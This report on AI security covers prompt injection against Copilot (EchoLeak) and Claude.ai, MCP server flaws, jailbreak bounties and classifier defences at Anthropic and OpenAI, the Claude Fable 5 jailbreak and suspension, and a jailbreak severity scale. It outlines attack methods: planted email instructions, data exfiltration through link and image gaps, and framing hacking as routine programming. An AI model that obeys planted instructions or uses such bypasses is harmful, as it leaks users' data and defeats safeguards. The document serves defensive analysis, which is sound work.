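The overflow was already known. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but had not described the change as a security fix. A CVE entry followed in May 2026, according to *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026). Debian, the version of Linux on which Discourse built its standard package, was still supplying the vulnerable code in July. The flaw's severity rating in the CVE entry was 7.1 out of 10. Discourse later rated it 8.8 in its own product, where an attacker could take over a server by uploading an image.

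Early on 25 July the researchers gained control of the forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, then gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. One account belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had the employee's Codex propose a harmless change to that code.

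Hacktron had already sent OpenAI a report through Bugcrowd that morning. It added the new proof in the afternoon and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission. Discourse received a separate report through HackerOne and had its own fix ready two days later. It also isolated its image processing so that a similar flaw would do less damage. Discourse published an advisory on 28 July because anyone running their own copy of the software had to rebuild it. Hacktron waited until 13 September to publish the full account.

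OpenAI paid $6,500, when its highest reward was $100,000. It said the payment was only for the flaw on its own side, because its rules explicitly excluded tests of the forum. The exclusion is reasonable, since OpenAI can't freely invite strangers to attack servers that another company runs. But criminals ignore such rules, and researchers who had followed them might never have shown that the forum led to the source code.

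CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* linked the case to concerns about how vulnerable large language models are to attack. That is misleading, because nobody had to trick an OpenAI model. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, blames slow patching and weak sign-in security, and points out that humans chose the target and found the route. This account of the causes is fair, but Claude still sped up the project, which took less than 72 hours.

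OpenAI's own product, Codex, also made the consequences worse. A stolen Codex account exposes whatever its owner has connected to it, which can include code, email and workplace chat, whereas a stolen forum account would normally expose some posts and private messages.

### An email that Copilot obeyed

In the Hacktron case, Codex did what the person controlling the account told it to do. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a mistake by the model itself at its center. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, made it public in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, chats and files. Aim Labs showed that an outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential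 material from the employee's other documents to the attacker.

Aim Labs reported this third-party prompt injection to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft nevertheless recorded the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. OpenAI, by contrast, would not usually assign a CVE identifier to a flaw on its own servers.

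Besides getting the model to follow planted instructions, the attack had to get its message past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch such instructions, and then get the stolen information out of the company. The information left through gaps in the rules about which links and images a reply could contain and which addresses a browser could contact. Web developers have dealt with gaps like these for decades.

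The developer can train the model or the classifier to recognise the planted message, but an attacker can reword it. The developer can also prevent replies from contacting outside addresses, which keeps the information inside however the message is worded. This restriction is harder to apply to an agent that has to send email or visit websites, because the agent needs some of the same routes an attacker would use.

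Oasis Security reported a similar attack on Anthropic's Claude.ai that combined a hidden prompt injection, a way to extract data, and an open redirect, an ordinary web flaw that lets a link to a trusted site send visitors elsewhere. Anthropic had fixed the injection when Oasis published its research and was still working on the other flaws, according to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*. Fixing the injection was enough to break the attack as reported, but until Anthropic fixed the other flaws, someone who found a new injection could have tried to use them again.

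### Flaws in the connectors for AI agents

Many agents reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and gave to a Linux Foundation body a year later. A company that wants agents to use its product writes an MCP server, a program that carries out agents' requests. If the server doesn't check those requests properly, anyone who can influence an agent may be able to exploit the flaw.

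In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on MCP. Its researchers started by hand and then used an AI testing tool called Peter, which shortened the search to three days, according to Matthews (2026) in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. They did not break into Anthropic's systems, and they mostly blamed the developers who had implemented MCP, not the protocol.

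One of the flaws was in a server that lets AI assistants operate a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. In a test account, Alt Security bypassed some of the server's authentication checks and performed operations the server should have refused. AWS confirmed the vulnerability on 27 October, told users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar, who had reported it. Three more flaws, in a tool for working with code repositories, could expose source code and passwords in some installations. Another, in the AI platform Ruflo, could give an attacker a way into a private network.

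The AWS server already had a history of such flaws, none of which a better-behaved model would have fixed. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026), a bulletin from March, describes a way around the limits on which local files the server could use. Varonis, the security company that discovered it, warned that a harmless convenience in a command-line program can become a vulnerability once outsiders can reach it through an agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), from July, describes a failure in the rules customers could set to forbid particular operations. If the server failed to load the necessary data when it started, it kept running without checking those rules.

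Developers also repeat one another's mistakes. Google, JPMorgan, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, whose findings Stanciuc (2026) covered in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*. The flaw let outsiders make a server send requests for them, possibly to machines they could not reach directly. A larger search found 253 verified vulnerabilities in 118 servers, as Divya reported in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (2026).

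Developers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities Alt Security had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unpatched in late November. Outsiders cannot check that number while the reports remain private, and Alt Security has a testing tool to promote. Some of the delay may also be normal during an embargo. Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen said businesses receive more warnings than they can handle.

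Some MCP servers will probably never be fixed because their developers have abandoned them. AI coding agents still install these servers, which they learned about from old training data (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*). Even a good vulnerability report on such a server achieves little unless someone gets the agents, or the people using them, to choose other software.

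A developer may also disagree that a reported problem needs fixing. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three problems in AI tools. Two received CVE identifiers, but Microsoft rejected the third, saying the software was working as intended.

### Two hundred flaw reports at DEF CON

Such disagreements are harder to settle when the complaint is about a model's answers. In August 2024, a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested the flaw-reporting process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, used together with WildGuard, a classifier meant to stop harmful exchanges. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers wrote a model card, a document setting out a model's purpose and expected performance, and deliberately filled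 it with claims no model could meet. The organisers then told the hackers they would find no flaws.

Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. To win money, a participant had to show, with supporting evidence, that a problem was important and contradicted the model card. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

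The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the hacker had produced only one example of a known kind of failure. Even several examples can prove little. If a model card says a filter misses 2 per cent of harmful requests, a hacker who tries 500 should expect about ten to get through. A report containing only those ten would look alarming, even though the filter had performed as described.

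The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, including failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Automatic scoring caused more confusion than it resolved. Participants also had no convenient way to label answers as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues considered the most useful missing feature.

One successful participant, a policy researcher, ignored the filter and examined the model card instead. The card could be read as endorsing OLMo for legal advice, so the researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes invented parts of it. In response, the panel revised the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That may be true for people who read model cards, but the edit did not change how OLMo answered legal questions.

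The reports also led the panel to a weakness in how WildGuard and OLMo worked together. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than replacing OLMo's answer with a fixed refusal. The refusal therefore still depended on the model that the hacker was trying to manipulate. This arrangement, which participants could not see, was more permissive than the panel had expected and made jailbreaks easier. Guaranteeing the refusal would have improved the system without retraining OLMo.

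Most participants attacked the filter. One of them, a security engineer, began by submitting single prompts that had produced harmful answers and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. To keep people like him interested, the panel introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. It received so many single jailbreaks that it withdrew the $50 reward for them at the end of the first day.

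The engineer complained again, but then learned to build a broader case. He won two of the $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. Including his smaller rewards, he earned $2,350, nearly a third of what the panel paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments, and they recommend that developers recognise single examples in some limited way.

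## Bounties for jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests

Anthropic and OpenAI set jailbreakers a harder task than the DEF CON panel did. Both offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak and little or nothing for one that works on only a single harmful request.

### Why one harmful answer matters less than ten

The companies reward universal jailbreaks because of how they expect serious misuse to happen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person would need detailed help at many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question leaves them stuck at the next step, while a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

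The paper illustrates this with an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If partial information is useless and the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6 per cent, and the chance of getting twenty is about 1 in 27,000. These figures exaggerate the protection, because a trick that works on one chemistry question will often work on a similar one, and a partial answer can still help. Sharma and colleagues present their own version as an illustration, not an estimate.

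OpenAI reasons similarly about cyberattacks. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each exchange would raise the attacker's costs and make the model's work worse.

The argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is weaker for an attacker who is already an expert and lacks only one or two answers. OpenAI's biological threat model includes such people. According to OpenAI, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5 before its April 2026 release, concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. Universal jailbreaks are a sensible first priority, but a developer that rewarded only those would hear less about narrow jailbreaks that could help an expert.

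A fixed list of questions about weapons also addresses most of Google's objections to paying for jailbreaks, though duplicate submissions are still a problem. Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks it considers novel, and OpenAI reserved the main prize in its earlier rounds for the first person to succeed.

### The 2024 trial

The first of these tests began with Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a call for applicants in the summer of 2024. The company wanted outsiders to attack prototype classifiers before it used them in a product. One classifier screened what the user typed and another screened what the model wrote. About 800 people applied. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, mostly the highest scorers. Of these, 183 became active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the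 classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Participants received ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full $15,000, they had to find a single jailbreak that made the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer all ten in detail. Smaller payments depended on how many questions they got the model to answer.

To define "in detail" for grading, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question several times, then used those answers to write a rubric listing the points a useful answer would contain. A grading model counted how many of these points appeared in a participant's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the model without safeguards. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

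Nobody cleared all ten questions. HackerOne, which ran the programme, received 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues removed those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded, and analysed the remaining 85. Nine reports cleared more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report cleared more than five, and no participant cleared more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports cleared the easiest question, but only four cleared the hardest. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial successes.

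Even the partial successes may overstate how much dangerous information got out. Participants found it easier to satisfy the rubric than to defeat the classifiers. The researchers found that many of the highest-scoring answers contained the expected technical terms but would not have helped anyone carry out the task.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly detected the harmful text, but a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

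The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

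### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic published those figures on 3 February 2025 and on the same day invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. This time it set eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and passed none.

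For five days nobody cleared all eight questions. Then four participants did. Anthropic judged one jailbreak, by the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, to be universal. It called a second one borderline because the jailbreak needed substantial changes from one question to the next, and decided that the other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. On the third day, the company had promised $10,000 to the first person to clear every question and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It added prizes for the other two winners, bringing the total to $55,000.

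Two features made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could retrain them when it found a weakness and investigate users who repeatedly set them off. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and does not have to report a success.

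### Later rounds and cheaper classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic raised its maximum bounty to $25,000 for an invitation-only test of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

The older design, which used separate classifiers for input and output, proved vulnerable in longer testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions when this design guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The testers who found them said they had needed 27 hours on average. They exploited the fact that neither classifier evaluated the conversation as a whole.

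Anthropic's next design used one classifier that reads the model's answer together with the user's request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the company added a smaller classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally while writing, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost.

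Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets a model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table gives the results of human testing for each design.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks clearing all eight questions | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost, first design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
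| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for the system it described in early 2025. The company also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The drop is about a third when measured against the first design in the table, which refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

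The improvement in security is harder to establish because the counts are so small. The final design had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so the final design's result could be partly luck. Together, the three newer designs had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the payment rules along the way.

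A jailbreak can also make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with the other. Because the size of the drop varied, the researchers expected that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

Anthropic's programme now runs continuously and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers only biological threats, and the payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers the jailbreak produces are. Applicants go through HackerOne and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those accepted get free access to a copy of the newest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic also wants the programme to be the main channel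 for reporting universal jailbreaks already posted publicly.

### OpenAI's biological-risk bounty

OpenAI started later, in July 2025, and now offers more. Its first round covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to ten biological and chemical questions in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) repeated these prizes in September and also required that the prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation system.

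The round that opened in April 2026 had only five questions and covered GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) still offered a main prize of $25,000, but the listed rewards no longer included a separate prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced that this round would become a continuous private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and later models. Its public terms still name GPT-5.6 as the newest model, although OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Like Anthropic, OpenAI must approve applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

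The announcements do not report how many people took part, how many hours they worked or whether anyone won. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted more people to try, or because someone had succeeded and it wanted to find further weaknesses.

OpenAI's earlier challenges were also narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because the $25,000 prize required one prompt that worked on every question. A criminal can start again after a refusal and use a different prompt for each question, so they might succeed even if nobody won the prize.

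### What it means to find nothing

Anthropic published enough about its 2024 trial to estimate how strong the evidence was. The simplest model assumes that every hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, regardless of who is testing or what happened before. If testers find such jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. For 3,000 hours, that gives a rate of one per 1,000 hours.

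If the true rate were higher than one per 1,000 hours, a trial of this length would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. One per 1,000 hours is therefore an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, and the true rate could be anywhere below it, including zero.

The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using 4,720 hours would lower the bound to about one jailbreak per 1,580 hours, but people may overstate how long they worked, so 3,000 is a sensible choice.

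Even one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours is not very reassuring for a popular product. At that rate, a hundred people who each spent ten hours would together have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and whoever found it could post it online for everyone else.

Participants in the public challenge found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At exactly that rate, a 3,000-hour trial would turn up none 44 per cent of the time, so a trial can easily miss a weakness. The questions and the guarded system differed between the two tests, but chance alone could explain why participants found a universal jailbreak in one and not the other.

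#### Unequal skill

The model's least realistic assumption is that an hour of a beginner's work is equal to an hour of an expert's. Suppose instead that one person in 200 can find a universal jailbreak within a few days and the rest never will. A group of 183 people chosen at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of including no such person. In that case, the trial would find nothing however many hours the group worked, but the first capable attacker would still break the system within days.

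On this view, the number of people matters more than the number of hours. If none of 183 people succeeds, the upper bound on the share who could succeed with similar effort is about 1.6 per cent, or one in sixty. This bound assumes that the participants resemble real attackers. Anthropic chose them partly for their ethics, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the group represented only some possible adversaries.

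Cunningham and colleagues give evidence of this problem in a footnote. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the third design in the table without finding a jailbreak that succeeded on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though this took automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the table therefore reflects who took part in the bounty and does not show that the system was unbreakable.

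The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This is another reason to have both specialist teams and bounty hunters test a system, though it does not show that the model's biological safeguards would fail too.

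#### Limited incentives

Bounties also have to attract skilled people. The $95,000 Anthropic paid in 2024 comes to about $20 an hour, using the central estimate of hours spent. Someone who thought they had a 5 per cent chance of winning the full $15,000 could expect $750 on average. A good security researcher might reasonably spend a day or two on it before returning to better-paid work, while a determined attacker might keep going for months.

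Participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, because that was enough to get paid. Sharma and colleagues note that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000, moved money from partial successes to universal ones, and added 5 per cent for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. Under these terms, bounty participants still failed to find the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found, so better pay alone was not enough.

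Paying only for the first success, as OpenAI did in earlier rounds, also gives researchers less reason to continue if they suspect that somebody else has already won. The search may then stop after one jailbreak even when there are several to find.

#### A changing target

A null result applies to the system tested, which may not be the one customers use. The 2024 prototype was so strict that Anthropic had to change it before selling it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design in the table without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the simple model, this gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, which is a weaker bound than the prototype's even though the new design may well be more secure.

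OpenAI's models change quickly too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors that run AI models) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it tries to reproduce and fix those that people report. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company also checks new models against old attacks. These checks can show that known weaknesses are gone, but they are less useful for finding weaknesses that an update has introduced, such as the software mistake that let text past the classifier in 2024.

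A continuous bounty keeps people testing the current version, but it divides their effort among versions. If participants spend 3,000 hours over a year in which the developer releases six versions, each version gets about 500 hours. If they found no universal jailbreaks in the newest version, the upper bound on the discovery rate would still be as high as about one per 170 hours.

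## Rating how dangerous a jailbreak is

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgently to respond. For ordinary vulnerabilities, security teams usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, and the CVE entry for the image-library flaw that Hacktron exploited lists a score of 7.1.

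### How CVSS works and why it fits jailbreaks badly

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), which divides the questions a rater answers into four groups. The Base group covers qualities of the vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Threat group covers things that change over time, such as whether working attack code exists. The Environmental group adjusts the score to a particular organisation, and the Supplemental group adds information without changing the score.

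These questions allow about 15 million combinations of answers. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted the combinations into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts also helped set the boundaries between severity bands, such as "high" (7.0 to 8.9) and "critical" (9.0 or more). Because the scores reflect a ranking, an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4.

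CVSS would rate many dangerous jailbreaks as harmless because it has no question about what the attacker learned. Someone who talks a model into explaining how to make a weapon hasn't read another person's files, altered a record or knocked a service offline. If a rater answers "none" to every question about impact, the score is zero, however easy the jailbreak is.

The fixed Base score is also a problem. A jailbreak matters less once attackers can get the same help from a search engine or another model, even if the jailbreak itself hasn't changed.

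Security teams criticize CVSS even for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that the usual score omits whether criminals are exploiting a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. It cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a method that takes more of the circumstances into account.

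### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a widely used model came off the market because of a disagreement about how severe one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners doing defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, the public version, used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, that result rules out only rates above about one per 330 hours, with 95 per cent confidence.

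Within days, Amazon researchers reported that they could get past a safeguard by presenting security work as routine programming. They said Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, and would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

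David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separated Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly". He argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

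Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models gave the same results. It did not think the bypass justified recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

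Anthropic had also shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Her paper for Luta Security, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, says the model had been doing normal defensive work, since defenders constantly need to find bugs, repair them and test the repairs. In her view, the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her.

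Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. They argued that Mythos-class models were good but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders would lose more from the controls than attackers would. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence about what AI models in general could do than about this jailbreak.

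Sacks was mainly concerned that a barrier had failed, and it had. But the critics, who cared more about what got through, have the stronger case on that point because Anthropic named the other models that could do the same things. The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss as routine defence, because the rules for Fable 5 that Anthropic published in early July treat developing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block even for professionals. The best argument that the demonstration did little harm is that an attacker could have got it elsewhere.

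The government may have had other reasons to act. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, asked whether hostility towards Anthropic was behind these restrictions. Sacks denied that they were connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government. A source told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If that suspicion influenced the decision, a better way of rating jailbreaks would not have resolved all of the government's concerns.

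On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

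Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the kind of problem Moussouris had predicted. She titled her July follow-up *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

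When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same vulnerabilities. The block may therefore make very little difference to an attacker, depending on how Opus 4.8's own safeguards respond.

No developer could meet a rule requiring it to fix every jailbreak before selling a model. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Developers and governments therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify drastic action.

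### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined a method for rating jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return and published a fuller draft a few days later. It was working on the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for jailbreaks that are only informational to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

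| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models give the same help | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does the same technique work for? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
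| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but gives an expert hacker something new would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker already needs much of the expertise to pick out the few correct answers.

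The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, however, the rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's examples range from a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, at CJS-4, to a tutorial-style database attack, at CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

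Raters can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it if, for instance, the model has revealed a previously unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

#### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. Log4Shell had a CVSS score of 10 and let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that about 10 per cent of all digital assets were vulnerable.

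Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021, before the vulnerability was public, and the model had found it. Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. The jailbreak's capability gain would have been high, because it would have given the attacker a way, unknown to any defender, into a large share of the world's computers.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it, so the capability gain is zero. The rater stops there and records CJS-0.

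Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, rightly, because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021. That score measures the severity of the vulnerability. The CJS scale is closer to what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to tighten a safeguard, because it measures how much the jailbroken model helps an attacker find or exploit the vulnerability.

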